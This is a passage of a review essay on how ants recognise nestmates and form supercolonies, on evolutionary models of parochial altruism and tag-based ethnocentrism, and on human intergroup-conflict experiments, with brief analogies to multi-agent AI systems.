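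Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* describes an experiment in which researchers put young ants, whose odour was still faint, into colonies of a different line. After a month, the fostered ants smelled like their hosts and did not attack them. The tolerance applied only to the line that had fostered them.

Tolerance also depended on continued contact. Two weeks after the researchers isolated fostered ants from their hosts, aggression had returned, and Rockefeller University says this took about one week. The isolated ants' odour also drifted back toward its original form, and their former hosts eventually attacked them. Occasional meetings were enough to preserve tolerance for more than a month, but the same schedule did not create it in ants that lacked it.

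Ants that had lived apart from their own line since the egg stage still accepted its members. This acceptance might be innate, or an ant might learn its line's odour from its own body.

Odour alone may be enough to change the template. In *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile in Acromyrmex echinatior*, researchers exposed leafcutter ants to an extract of another species' hydrocarbons for three days. The median time the ants spent threatening that odour with open jaws fell from half a second to zero, so there was little hostility to reduce. Exposure to the odour of strangers from their own species had no clear effect.

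Contact does not always calm ants. In *Contact between supercolonies elevates aggression in Argentine ants* (2007), Thomas, Payne-Makrisâ, Suarez and others found that hostile colonies fought more once they could interact and less after the researchers cut the connection. Two American species of *Pheidole* instead become less aggressive toward ants they meet repeatedly. *Ants hold a grudge* reports that ants can learn the odours of both friends and enemies in brief encounters, which might explain why contact has such different results. A young ant that shares food with strangers might learn something different from an adult that fights them at a border, but none of these experiments compared the two situations directly.

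A colony may not have a single template or threshold, because each worker has its own history. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* models recognition as the combined responses of many workers, whose standards shift with the ants they meet. It cites evidence that workers outside the nest are more aggressive than those inside.

### Colonies with several queens

Some ant colonies have one queen and others have many. Several queens, especially unrelated ones, produce more varied workers, which should give the colony a wider range of odours. A worker that grows up among these odours might form a broader template and accept more strangers.

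*Social Structure and Genetic Distance Mediate Nestmate Recognition and Aggressiveness* tested this in 35 colonies of *Pheidole pallidula* from one site in France, 13 with a single queen and 22 with several. The researchers paired workers and scored each encounter from 0 (ignoring each other) to 4 (prolonged fighting). Against strangers, workers from single-queen colonies averaged 3.15 and those from colonies with several queens averaged 2.83. The difference was statistically significant but small, and workers from both kinds of colony were plainly hostile.

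The proposed mechanism had weaker support. Colonies with several queens were more genetically diverse, and more diverse colonies were less aggressive, but colonies with several queens did not have more varied hydrocarbons than those with one. The ants may rely on only a few compounds, so comparing the whole mixture could miss the relevant variety. A broader template remains plausible because *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition* cites an experiment with artificially mixed colonies in which ants with more chemically varied nestmates were less aggressive toward outsiders.

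Having several queens can reduce hostility in some ants, but not reliably. The same French study lists fire ants and *Myrmica rubra* among the ants in which single-queen colonies are more aggressive, and five species in which social structure made no difference. *Discrimination against foreign male and female reproductives in complex insect families* also found no link between the number of queens and how well nests discriminated.

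### Peace within supercolonies and war between them

In most ant species, a colony stops growing at a certain size. In a few, young queens stay in the colony to breed, and groups of queens and workers walk to nearby sites to start new nests that remain part of it. With enough food and nest sites, such a colony can keep growing and become a supercolony, a very large society of many nests whose workers do not fight one another.

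Argentine ants form the largest known supercolony. Moffett reports that it extends about 1,000 km in California, 6,000 km in Europe and 2,800 km in Australia, and that it also has populations in New Zealand, Hawaii and Japan. People spread it accidentally in cargo. An ant taken from one of these regions to another joins the local workers after at most a brief inspection.

Three other supercolonies compete with this one near San Diego, and ants from different colonies kill each other. The borders are centimetres wide and kilometres long, and fighting between just two of the colonies kills more than a million ants each month. Thomas, Payne-Makrisâ and colleagues (2006), in *When supercolonies collide*, located 16 places where supercolonies met, visited nine of them every week for six months, and found intense fighting that did not die down.

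The study also compared the ants' genes using FST, a measure that is 0 when two groups carry the same variants at the same frequencies and approaches 1 as they share fewer. FST averaged 0.08 between sites within a supercolony and 0.29 between supercolonies. The contrast was especially sharp at the borders, so the ants were hardly interbreeding with the neighbours they fought. Distance predicted neither aggression nor genetic difference.

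The same pattern appears in South Africa. Mothapo and Wossler (2011), in *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, tested nests from eight sites in the Western Cape. Ants from one nest near the town of Elim fought ants from every other site in six to nine of ten trials, and ants from another Elim nest in nine of ten. Among the remaining nests, ants from different sites fought in at most four of ten trials and usually in none.

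In a larger territory, a smaller share of the ants meet enemies, but the society is no less warlike. If a circular territory doubles in diameter, its area quadruples but its border only doubles, so at the same density the share of ants living near the border halves. *Supercolonies* (2010) points out that a large territory also gives the society a huge reserve of workers for attacks. This reserve lets the colony fight continuously, even though most of its ants never meet an enemy.

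Gordon disputes that these populations are single colonies, writing that no single giant colony of Argentine ants stretches for miles. Moffett answers that membership depends on a shared odour, not on contact between distant nests, and concedes that the argument is partly about words. Either way, ants tolerate those from distant nests in the same population but not those from across a border.

Peace between Argentine ant nests can harm other species. Ants that lose no workers to fights with neighbouring nests can put more resources into growth, which gives them an advantage over native ants. Van Wilgenburg and colleagues report that Argentine ants commonly reduce the numbers of native ants and other arthropods, which indirectly harms other species. In South Africa's fynbos shrubland, Argentine ants also disrupt relations between native ants and plants. Some of this damage comes from taking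 food and nest sites, which need not involve any attack.

The tawny crazy ant, *Nylanderia fulva*, another South American invader, remains capable of hostility. In *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*, Eyer, McDowell and colleagues (2018) paired workers from across its range in the United States. None attacked another, even when their nests were hundreds of kilometres apart. The researchers recorded the highest level of aggression in every trial with fire ants.

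### Why ants in a supercolony do not fight

Loss of genetic diversity may be one reason some ants stop fighting outsiders. The few ants that found an overseas population carry only some of their species' genetic variants (a genetic bottleneck). If odour depends on genes, their descendants' nests may smell so alike that workers cannot tell them apart. Eyer and colleagues examined 13 stretches of the tawny crazy ant's DNA and found 153 variants in South America but only 61 in the United States, a loss of 60%. Colonies are genetically distinct in South America, but the researchers found no genetic boundaries in the United States and concluded that the ants there form one supercolony more than 2,000 km across.

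Another invasive ant, *Brachymyrmex patagonicus*, provides some indirect support. It has kept its colony boundaries, and *Divide and conquer* suggests that it may have lost less diversity when it was introduced. Nobody had measured its diversity in its native range, though, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Selection could also have made ants more tolerant. Nests in a newly invaded area are often crowded, and colonies that fight all their neighbours lose workers, so colonies that ignore their neighbours could grow larger and replace them. Selection could also have removed rare odours. If most nests share an odour, they will attack a nest that smells different, and its odour may disappear with it. *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition* cites earlier work on Argentine ants in which genetically uniform colonies started fights with diverse ones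 more often than the reverse. If the diverse colonies also lose those fights, their odours would become rarer. Fighting would then make the population more uniform, and eventually more peaceful.

Moffett prefers a simpler account, in which the ants did not change. In Argentina, their colonies already contain many peaceful nests and can spread for hundreds of metres before they meet other colonies. Overseas, a colony that met no strong competitors kept growing. This account is easy to confuse with the bottleneck, since a single founding colony brings both few genetic variants and one odour. The two accounts differ on whether workers now tolerate ants that their ancestors would have attacked. After a bottleneck they might, because colonies that once had distinct odours now smell the same. In Moffett's account, workers still accept only members of their own colony.

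Argentine ants at the borders in California and South Africa still recognise and kill outsiders, whatever diversity they have lost, which favours Moffett's account for this species. The case of the tawny crazy ant is less settled because its American population has no known border where the account could be tested. *Ritualized aggressive behavior reveals distinct social structures in native and introduced range* found pairs of nests in Uruguay that did not fight, which suggests that some colonies there already occupied several nests before any invasion.

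Diet might also affect which ants are treated as outsiders, because ants can pick up hydrocarbons from their prey. Van Wilgenburg and colleagues gave 32 Argentine ant nests in the field extra food (flies, cockroaches, crickets or egg) for four weeks. This did not start fights between nests of the same supercolony or end hostility between supercolonies. In a more extreme laboratory version, one diet reduced aggression between supercolonies, but they still fought often.

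Hostile colonies might also merge. Buczkowski, Wang and Craig (2023), in *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants*, tested this in *Tapinoma sessile*, which has small colonies in North American woodland and supercolonies in cities. City ants from different colonies were as aggressive toward each other as woodland ants were, at about 3.3 on a scale that ended at 4. When pairs of city colonies had to compete for one nest in a laboratory arena, all 18 trials ended in a merger within five days, but after a week an average of 61% of the workers and 18% of the queens had died.

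Such mergers are probably rare outdoors, where the losing ants can leave. Buczkowski and colleagues also cite evidence that workers within city colonies are closely related, which would be surprising if unrelated colonies had merged to form them. In Argentine ants, Thomas and colleagues found even more direct evidence against merging. Supercolonies that had long been in contact were still fighting and hardly exchanging genes.

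Peace on this scale may not last over evolutionary time. Relatedness between nestmate workers of the tawny crazy ant averages 0.57 in its native range but only 0.04 in the United States, measured against other tawny crazy ants there. By Hamilton's rule, a worker in the United States gains almost nothing by helping a random nestmate. Eyer and colleagues got 0.16 when they compared nestmates with the species as a whole. The relevant figure depends on which ants are competing to leave descendants. *Societies Drifting Apart* reports a suggestion that supercolonies are an evolutionary dead end, because selfish behaviour should eventually spread inside them, but notes that workers in yellow crazy ant supercolonies are closely related.

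If a supercolony is an ordinary colony that grew, its ants never became tolerant of outsiders. The colony expanded until most of the ants they met were members. Observers can easily mistake the resulting lack of fighting for a peaceful temperament. According to *Supercolonies*, before researchers knew that California had several supercolonies, they did not think Argentine ants there fought one another at all. Developers could make the same mistake about AI agents if they tested each agent only with copies of itself.

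## Models in which fighting between groups favours hostility

In a model, researchers can add or remove fighting between groups to see whether hostility toward outsiders still evolves, which they cannot do with the evolution of real ants. Two economists, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, simulated small human groups that could go to war, and hostility toward outsiders spread. When biologists modelled neighbouring groups of social insects without war, selection favoured neither harming other groups nor helping them. The two results are compatible, and together they narrow down which kind of competition between groups breeds hostility.

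### A simulated war

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) gave each agent two heritable traits, which combine to make four types. An agent is either an altruist, which helps its group at a loss to itself, or a non-altruist. It is also either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant.

| | Altruist | Non-altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial | Helps its group, provokes conflict with outsiders and fights | Provokes conflict but does not fight |
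| Tolerant | Helps its group and trades with outsiders | Trades with outsiders and contributes nothing to its group |

Only parochial altruists fight, because non-altruists will not risk death for their group. The simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents. All of them start as tolerant non-altruists, and the other types arise by mutation. As Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, set it out, each generation goes through these steps:

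1. Each group meets another. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant agents in one group multiplied by their share in the other. Any other meeting is hostile.
2. A hostile meeting turns into a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, so evenly matched groups rarely fight.
3. The group with more parochial altruists wins with a probability of one half plus half that difference. Otherwise the war is a draw.
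4. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If one side wins, each remaining member of the losing group dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference.
5. The winners' offspring replace the dead.
6. The members of each group share the benefits of altruism and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs.
7. A quarter of each group moves to other groups at random.

Without war, tolerant non-altruists do best within any group, because altruism and parochialism both lower an agent's payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but all 26 members share the benefit equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. In a peaceful meeting, a tolerant agent gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, while a parochial agent gains nothing.

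Suppose group A has 13 parochial altruists and group B has 6, and everyone else is a tolerant non-altruist.

| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting is hostile | 1 − (13/26 × 20/26) | 62% |
| A hostile meeting becomes a war | 13/26 − 6/26 | 27% |
| A wins the war | ½ + ½ × 0.27 | 63%, otherwise a draw |
| Fighters die | 14% of 13 and 14% of 6 | About 2 in A and 1 in B |
| Others in B die if A wins | 2.5 × 0.27, or 67% of the remaining 25 | About 17 |

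Overall, the two groups have about a one in six chance of going to war. If A wins, about eight of B's original members survive, and the offspring of A's survivors fill the other 18 places. Across the two groups, the number of altruists and the number of parochial agents each rise from 19 to about 22. The number of agents with both traits hardly changes, because offspring inherit the traits separately and may get altruism from one parent and tolerance from the other. Choi and Bowles chose this rule so that inheritance would not link the two traits.

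Fighting is still disadvantageous for the individual fighter. One more fighter would raise group A's chance of winning a war by only about two percentage points, and would have a 14% chance of dying in it. Choi and Bowles found that a parochial altruist would have left substantially more offspring as another type, even after they accounted for the greater risk of defeat its group would then face.

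If the earlier numerical example had included many groups, the raiders would also have helped bystanders. In the war model, the winners' offspring replace the dead, so bystanders get no share of the gain.

### Two stable outcomes

The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two stable states.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altruists, and of parochial agents | About 15% each | About 85% each |
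| Share with both traits | 4% | Two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings | 24% | Three-quarters |

In the peaceful state, most agents are selfish traders, which give nothing to their own group and profit from exchange with other groups. In the warlike state, most agents help their groupmates and fight outsiders. The same model can therefore produce hostility or peace, depending on which state the population reaches by chance.

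Relatively little killing sustains the warlike state. War killed 3.6% of the population per generation, or about 19 of the 520 agents, roughly as many as died in A's single victory in the example. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans that is more than three times as high. Most hostile meetings in this state don't lead to war, because groups full of fighters tend to be evenly matched. Wars were most frequent when parochial altruists made up 40 to 70% of the population and groups differed more from one another.

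Both states are self-sustaining because of who meets whom. Groups trade peacefully mainly when both have many tolerant members, so the gains from trade go mostly to tolerant agents. Groups go to war mainly when one has many more parochial altruists than the other, so parochial altruists are overrepresented among the winners, who gain, and underrepresented among the losers. This resembles the condition for spite that Patel and colleagues described.

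Random mutation, migration and luck in war occasionally pushed the population from one state to the other. A switch to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years for humans. Larger groups and more migration made the groups more alike, so both parochial altruists and war deaths became rarer. Heavier losses among the defeated made both more common. As the death rate among fighters rose, war deaths first increased and then fell, because few parochial altruists survived to start wars. Plausible changes in how much altruism harmed the altruist or helped others made little difference.

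Moving agents between AI teams would be the counterpart of migration. It should weaken selection for hostility, but it may take a lot of movement, because the warlike state persisted in the simulation even though a quarter of each group moved every generation.

### How kinship and competition cancel out

Choi and Bowles deliberately made conditions hard for altruism by fixing group size, so without war a group of altruists sends no more offspring into the next generation than a selfish group. They note that this setup is equivalent to earlier models in which local competition exactly offsets the benefits of altruism. Peter Taylor published such a model in 1992, and *From inter-group conflict to inter-group cooperation* (Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson, 2022) extended it to relations between groups.

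Taylor's population lives in patches, each with a fixed number of breeding places. Many offspring stay where they were born, so neighbours are often relatives, and by Hamilton's rule this should favour helping them. But the extra offspring that result from the help also need places to breed. If they stay, they compete with other offspring born in the patch, many of which are relatives too. Selection favours a behaviour only if

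−c + br − (b − c)φ²R > 0

Here c is the number of offspring the actor loses, b is the number its neighbours gain, r is its relatedness to them, and φ is the chance that a breeder was born in the patch where it breeds. R is the actor's average relatedness to everyone in the patch, including itself. The last term is the loss from competition among relatives. An act adds b − c offspring to the patch, and φ² is the chance that an extra offspring and the one it displaces both come from that patch.

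The terms cancel because r equals φ²R once the population reaches equilibrium. Two breeders in a patch can be related only if both were born there, which has probability φ². Their parents are then two random draws, with replacement, from the patch's previous generation, and the average relatedness between such draws is R. Substituting r for φ²R reduces the left side of the condition to −c(1 − r), which does not contain b.

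Suppose each patch has two breeders and φ² is one half. Then r settles at 1/3 and R at 2/3, and a behaviour that costs the actor 1 has these effects:

| Behaviour | b | Cost plus effect on relatives | Effect through competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 6 | +1 | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| Helping ten times as much | 60 | +19 | −19.67 | −0.67 |
| Harming | −6 | −3 | +2.33 | −0.67 |

In this model, all three behaviours are equally unsuccessful, because helping some relatives crowds out others and harming some makes room for others. A behaviour can spread only if it benefits the actor itself.

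Rodrigues and colleagues then divided each patch into several groups. Offspring could stay in their group, move to a neighbouring group or leave for a distant patch. When fewer offspring leave the patch, neighbouring groups become more closely related, which favours helping them. But the offspring competing for places in the patch are also more closely related, which exactly offsets the advantage of helping.

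If movement between neighbouring groups becomes rarer, the groups become less related to one another, so harming a neighbour hurts fewer relatives. But fewer of the attacker's offspring would move into the places that harm frees up, so the attacker also gains less. These effects cancel out too, so how closely neighbouring groups are related does not by itself make them peaceful or hostile.

### What breaks the cancellation

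The cancellation depends on individuals competing with the same neighbours they help or harm. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, cooperation can evolve only if cooperation and competition occur at different spatial scales. War creates this difference in Choi and Bowles's simulation, because the winners' offspring can take the defeated group's places instead of competing for places in their own crowded group.

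The advantage may shrink if groups compete only with their neighbours. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, show that cooperative groups then compete mostly with other cooperative groups, which are harder to beat. Choi and Bowles instead matched groups at random, which made uneven contests more likely.

The way new groups form can also break the cancellation. Many ant colonies reproduce by budding, in which one or more queens leave with some workers to start a nest nearby. Rodrigues and colleagues expect conflict if unrelated buds settle in the same patch, since each group will consist of relatives surrounded by non-relatives. They expect tolerance if one large bud takes over a patch and splits into several groups.

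Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson (2023), in *The evolution of intergroup cooperation*, modelled patches with three groups, in which two groups could try to eliminate the third. A successful attack freed a breeding place for the attackers' offspring, but a failed one could kill the attackers. Selection favoured attacks most when two related resident groups faced an unrelated group from elsewhere. It opposed attacks when all three groups were residents, because they were all related. In patches with newcomers, attacks were more likely to evolve when they usually succeeded and when few offspring left their home patch.

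This pattern looks like parochial altruism among groups rather than individuals, since neighbouring groups tolerate each other and attack newcomers. In some versions, one resident group died while the other benefited. But the model's rules make newcomers the targets whenever they are present, on the grounds that residents have a home advantage. The model therefore shows when attacking newcomers is advantageous, not how groups come to single them out.

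The results also depend on what the attackers gain. If eliminating a rival lets the survivors produce more offspring, selection for attacks is stronger when offspring disperse widely, because the extra offspring compete less with their own relatives. Attacks can then evolve even among three resident groups. Where dispersal is very low, newcomers almost never arrive, so joining forces against them brings little benefit. Rodrigues and colleagues predict that ants which tolerate neighbouring nests will keep doing so only if outsiders might still arrive.

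### Competition between groups and cooperation within them

Competition between groups can also change how members treat one another. Reeve and Hölldobler's paper starts from several patterns in insect societies, according to the abstract reproduced in *Group selection & the bugs* (Khan, 2007). For example, cooperation is most elaborate among relatives, and large colonies tend to have less conflict over reproduction than small ones. The model, which ASU News summarises, explains such patterns as a tug-of-war in which members of a group compete over how to divide its resources, while the group competes with other groups over how much there is to divide.

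In a simple version, competition between groups leads agents to spend effort on their own group. Suppose each group consists of two unrelated agents, each with one unit of effort to divide between winning a larger share from its partner and winning more for the group. The winnings in each contest are divided in proportion to effort. With only one group, there is nothing to win from outside, so agents spend all their effort competing with their partners. With two groups, each agent does best to spend a third of its effort on the group, and with ten groups, 47%. If there are two groups unrelated to each other, a relatedness of one half between partners raises the effort spent on the group from a third to 60%.

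Members could help their group by gathering food faster just as easily as by raiding a neighbour. Whether they attack depends on whether attacking gains more than other uses of the same effort. Cooperation and conflict may still reinforce each other. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that cooperative groups accumulate stores, which make them attractive targets, and that conflict in turn favours more cooperation.

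### Whether the war model assumes its own result

The rules of the war model link altruism, hostility and victory. Only parochial altruists fight, and the side with more of them can never lose. A tolerant altruist sacrifices some of its own payoff to help its group in peacetime, but does nothing when enemies kill its groupmates. If tolerant altruists could fight in defence, their group might survive wars without being hostile to outsiders, and altruism might spread without parochialism. The simulation cannot test this because it contains no agent that fights only when attacked.

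Choi and Bowles did leave some important things open in their model. Earlier models assumed that groups fight, but in theirs the amount of war depends on which types are common. Altruism and hostility are inherited separately, and agents do not seek out their own kind. Choi and Bowles also say they have not shown that humans have a genetic predisposition to war, only that one could have evolved together with altruism. Their result shows that altruism and hostility can sustain each other when fighting requires both, which is much narrower than showing that selection between groups generally links the two.

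Defeat is also extremely deadly in the model. In the example, having seven more fighters was enough for the winning group to kill two-thirds of the losing group, and having eleven more would be enough to kill everyone in it. In *Parochial Altruism*, an editorial introducing ten studies, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) accept that the theory is logically consistent if ancient conflicts were frequent and brutal enough and had the right structure, but they describe the evidence for those assumptions as mixed.

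The assumptions fit many insects poorly. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, large-scale combat between colonies of the same species is relatively rare. Honeypot ants, for example, line up along a disputed border and adopt aggressive postures, and the smaller colony may give up territory. In the simulation, a weaker group cannot retreat. If it could, the winners would gain land but have fewer dead to replace, and having many fighters might be less of an advantage.

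### Experiments that separate help from harm

If altruism and hostility evolved together in humans, people should be willing to harm outsiders even when they can help their own group without doing so. Experimenters have tested this with games played for money. In one game, each player can keep a sum of money or contribute it to a pool that benefits the player's group and takes money from another group. Players could contribute out of loyalty, hostility or both, so a second version adds a pool that benefits the player's group just as much without affecting the other group.

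Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv compared the two versions in 2008. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, report that contributions to the harmful pool were about 30% in the first version and about 6% in the second. Total contributions rose when a harmless option was available. Most of the seeming hostility apparently came from a wish to help the group when the only way to do so was to harm the other group.

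Laboratory groups may be too artificial to provoke hostility, because their members have no shared history and the other group poses no threat outside the game. Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, some of them bitter rivals. When the fans could help their own group without harming the other, 23% chose to harm the other group and 56% chose to help only their own. Harm was much more common than in the earlier experiments, but the fans were no more likely to choose it against a hated rival than against fans of their own club.

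Rivalry did matter when people chose between helping only their own group and helping both groups at no extra cost. In that case, 60% of the fans withheld help from a strong rival. In a second study, 1,550 students who supported mainstream German political parties treated supporters of the far-right NPD most harshly. About half of those who contributed chose to harm NPD supporters when a harmless option was available, and 85% withheld help when they could have given it at no extra cost. People were more willing to exclude outsiders than to attack them, as those terms are used for AI agents above, though a moral conflict made both more common.

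Another reply is that players may hold back because the other group can harm them too. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, removed that risk by making the victims defenceless. In each of six rounds, 48 participants chose how much of 30 units of money to keep and how much to put into each of three projects. Project A benefited their group without harming anyone. Project B gave their group the same benefit but took part of the money from the victims. Project C destroyed the victims' money and benefited nobody.

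On average, participants put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C, so the harmful projects received 30 to 40% of what they didn't keep. Of the 33 people who chose B, 17 said they wanted to harm the other group, and 12 of those also mentioned the benefit to their own, though some people who chose B may not have cared where the money came from. This is the best evidence here that some people will harm outsiders without provocation or need, but harm was much less popular when it didn't benefit their own group.

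Fear may explain more of the aggression between groups than a wish to see outsiders suffer. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) sorted 176 Japanese students into groups by their taste in paintings and paired them up. Each student had 1,000 yen and could pay 100 to take away 500 from their partner, and whoever did so first was safe from retaliation. The attack rate was 19.3% whether the partner was from the student's own group or another. The sample was only large enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a smaller bias.

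An earlier experiment with the same kind of game tested the role of fear more directly. Almost half the players attacked when the partner could also attack, but only 1 of 26 did so when the partner could not. This seems to conflict with the harm to defenceless victims that Cacault and colleagues observed, but the games differ. In this one, a strike cost the attacker money and brought the attacker's group nothing, much like Project C, which was also unpopular.

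People can favour insiders without competing less with them. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024), people in 51 countries spent money either to take an opponent's funds or to protect their own. They spent more against opponents from their own country than against foreigners or strangers. In a later study, 400 British participants trusted compatriots more than foreigners but also spent more on attacking compatriots. How much a person favoured compatriots in the trust game did not predict how that person treated them in the contest. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders are inherited together as a single trait.

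None of these games reproduces the danger of war, so the results might differ under real threat. Bartusevičius, Amini Hajibashi and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 30 studies to argue that humans have evolved adaptations to war. Such adaptations could serve defence as well as attack, so they would not show that humans evolved to harm outsiders whenever they can. Silva and Mace, in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, ran field experiments in Northern Ireland before, during and after sectarian riots. According to Rusch and colleagues' summary, charitable giving to the other side fell during the violence, but so did giving to neutral causes and to people's own side. Donations are a poor measure of willingness to fight, but if conflict automatically made people more generous to their own group, giving to that group should have risen.

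## Models in which visible group markers favour discrimination

Choi and Bowles's simulated groups could kill each other and take each other's places. Other models leave out war. Their agents carry only a tag, such as a colour, and follow one rule for agents with the same tag and another for the rest. Agents that help only those with their own tag still often take over the population. Whether this shows selection turning agents against outsiders depends largely on whether refusing to help counts as hostility.

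### Hammond and Axelrod's grid

The political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published the best-known of these models in 2006. Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites whose edges wrap around, so every site has four neighbours. Each agent has one of four tags and two inherited rules, one for neighbours with its own tag and one for all others. Each rule is either to help or not to help. The grid starts empty, and every cycle has four steps:

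1. An agent with a random tag and random rules arrives at a random empty site.
2. Each agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and meets each of its neighbours once. Helping lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
3. In random order, each agent reproduces with the resulting probability, provided a site next to it is empty. The offspring settles there and inherits its parent's tag and rules, though each trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
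4. Each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

The meetings are one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each player does better by not helping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if neither does. The agents have no memory, so they cannot respond to how a neighbour treated them before.

The simulation runs for 2,000 cycles. Over the last 100, the four types had these average shares:

| Type | Helps its own tag | Helps other tags | Share of agents |
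|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

Halving or doubling the size of the grid, the number of tags or the cost of helping made little difference.

The ethnocentric agents in this model show in-group favouritism and exclusion. Some papers describe them as hostile to outsiders, but no agent in the model can take anything from another or damage it. An agent that refuses to help, which game theorists call "defection", only keeps the percentage point it would have given away. If its neighbour also refuses, both end up as if they had never met. Because agents have no hostile option, the model cannot be used to test whether selection would also favour hostility.

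### Why agents that help everyone lose ground

For the first few hundred cycles, the grid has plenty of empty space and most agents live in clusters of agents with the same tag. Humanitarian and ethnocentric agents behave identically inside these clusters, so neither has a consistent advantage. After about 300 cycles, the grid is full and clusters with different tags border one another. Almost 20% of meetings are then between agents with different tags, and ethnocentric agents gain an advantage.

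Suppose an ethnocentric agent and a humanitarian agent are neighbours on the border between their clusters, and each has three other neighbours from its own cluster. Exchanging help within its cluster raises each agent's chance of reproducing by 6 percentage points. The ethnocentric agent also gains 3 points from the humanitarian's help and gives none back, so its chance of reproducing is 21%. The humanitarian loses 1 point by helping and gets nothing in return, so its chance is 17%. Ethnocentric offspring therefore fill more of the sites that become empty along the border. In one set of 50 simulated worlds, humanitarians dominated early on in 16, but ethnocentric agents eventually won in all 50.

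This explanation depends only on the advantage to individual agents. Groups in the model do not reproduce or die as units, so the result gives little support to the premise that selection between groups causes hostility toward outsiders.

Helpful agents can withstand selfish ones without discriminating. When the ethnocentric type is removed, humanitarians do just as well and make up about 84% of the population. A grid of only humanitarians supports about 1,700 agents, compared with about 1,600 for a grid of only ethnocentric agents, because ethnocentric clusters exchange no help across their borders. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, likewise found that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. Ethnocentric agents win by taking help from humanitarians, which reduces cooperation in the whole population.

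### The tag as a sign of kinship

The most serious criticism of the model is that its tags are not arbitrary labels. Offspring settle beside their parents, so an agent's neighbours are mostly its relatives, and relatives nearly always have the same tag. Counting two agents as relatives if they descend from the same immigrant, 100 meetings between neighbours divide up as follows:

| | Same tag | Different tag |
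|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 71 | 3.5 |
| Non-relatives | 9 | 16.5 |

A neighbour with the same tag is a relative 89% of the time, and a neighbour with a different tag about 17%. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours it if relatedness is above one third. If we take the two percentages as rough estimates of relatedness, agents should help their own tag and refuse the others, as ethnocentric agents do. The estimates are rough because relatedness is measured against the population average and because some relatives have mutated. Agents cannot perceive kinship directly, so the tag stands in for it, as a colony's odour does for ants.

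If this explanation is right, ethnocentric agents should lose their advantage when the tag stops indicating kinship, and they do. Humanitarians overtake them once 30% of offspring are born with a different tag from their parent, or if ethnocentric agents mistake half of their same-tag neighbours for outsiders. When some agents can recognise relatives directly, those agents grow to 76% of the population and ethnocentric agents fall to 16%.

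Local interaction matters as much as the tag. If agents meet four random partners per cycle instead of their neighbours, selfish agents make up 86% of the population and ethnocentric agents 10%. On the grid, ethnocentric agents remain the largest group with four to 14 neighbours, but with 16 they only tie with selfish agents. Bausch found that small changes in where offspring settle greatly affected how often ethnocentric behaviour evolved, and concluded that local interaction is not enough unless agents are also very likely to meet close relatives.

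This criticism weakens the model more as an account of human prejudice than as a guide to AI agents. People discriminate among strangers in large societies, where a shared accent or flag is weak evidence of kinship. Copies of a program are clones, and an inherited tag could identify them very reliably. But a developer decides which agents meet, and copies that rarely meet have little to gain from recognising each other.

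### Movement and memory

Hammond and Axelrod's agents stay where they are born and can tell neighbours apart only by tag. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) changes both assumptions. Every agent has some chance of moving to a random empty site in each cycle. Agents also inherit one of two ways of judging others. Group-based agents can respond to their last meeting with anyone who has their current partner's tag, while individual-based agents ignore tags and can respond to their last meeting with that partner.

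When no agents moved, 75% were group-based after 30,000 cycles, and most of these helped agents with their own tag and refused to help others. When more than 2% of agents moved in each cycle, about 80% were individual-based. About 70% of those played tit-for-tat, doing whatever the other agent did last time.

Movement of 2% per cycle is low. Agents have a 10% chance of dying in every cycle, so only about 15% ever move. Choi and Bowles's warlike state survived more movement than this, perhaps because war kept refilling defeated groups with the victors' offspring. On the grid, only births next door rebuild clusters of relatives. As movement breaks up these clusters, agents meet more outsiders, and tags predict behaviour less well.

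When more than 10% of agents moved per cycle, most agents stopped helping anyone. Agents in the model also move at random, and De and colleagues note that mobility might not reduce discrimination if agents move mainly to join their own group. They also found that people in US states with more residents born elsewhere were less likely to agree that Americans should always buy American products (a correlation of −0.65). That fits the model, but opinions about imports are a weak measure of hostility, and states differ in many other ways.

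De and colleagues' agents remember individuals at no cost. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, made memory costly. Each of their players keeps track of some individuals and judges everyone else by the average behaviour of their group. If k of the n group members it deals with helped last time, the player helps a member of that group with probability

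s × k/n + r

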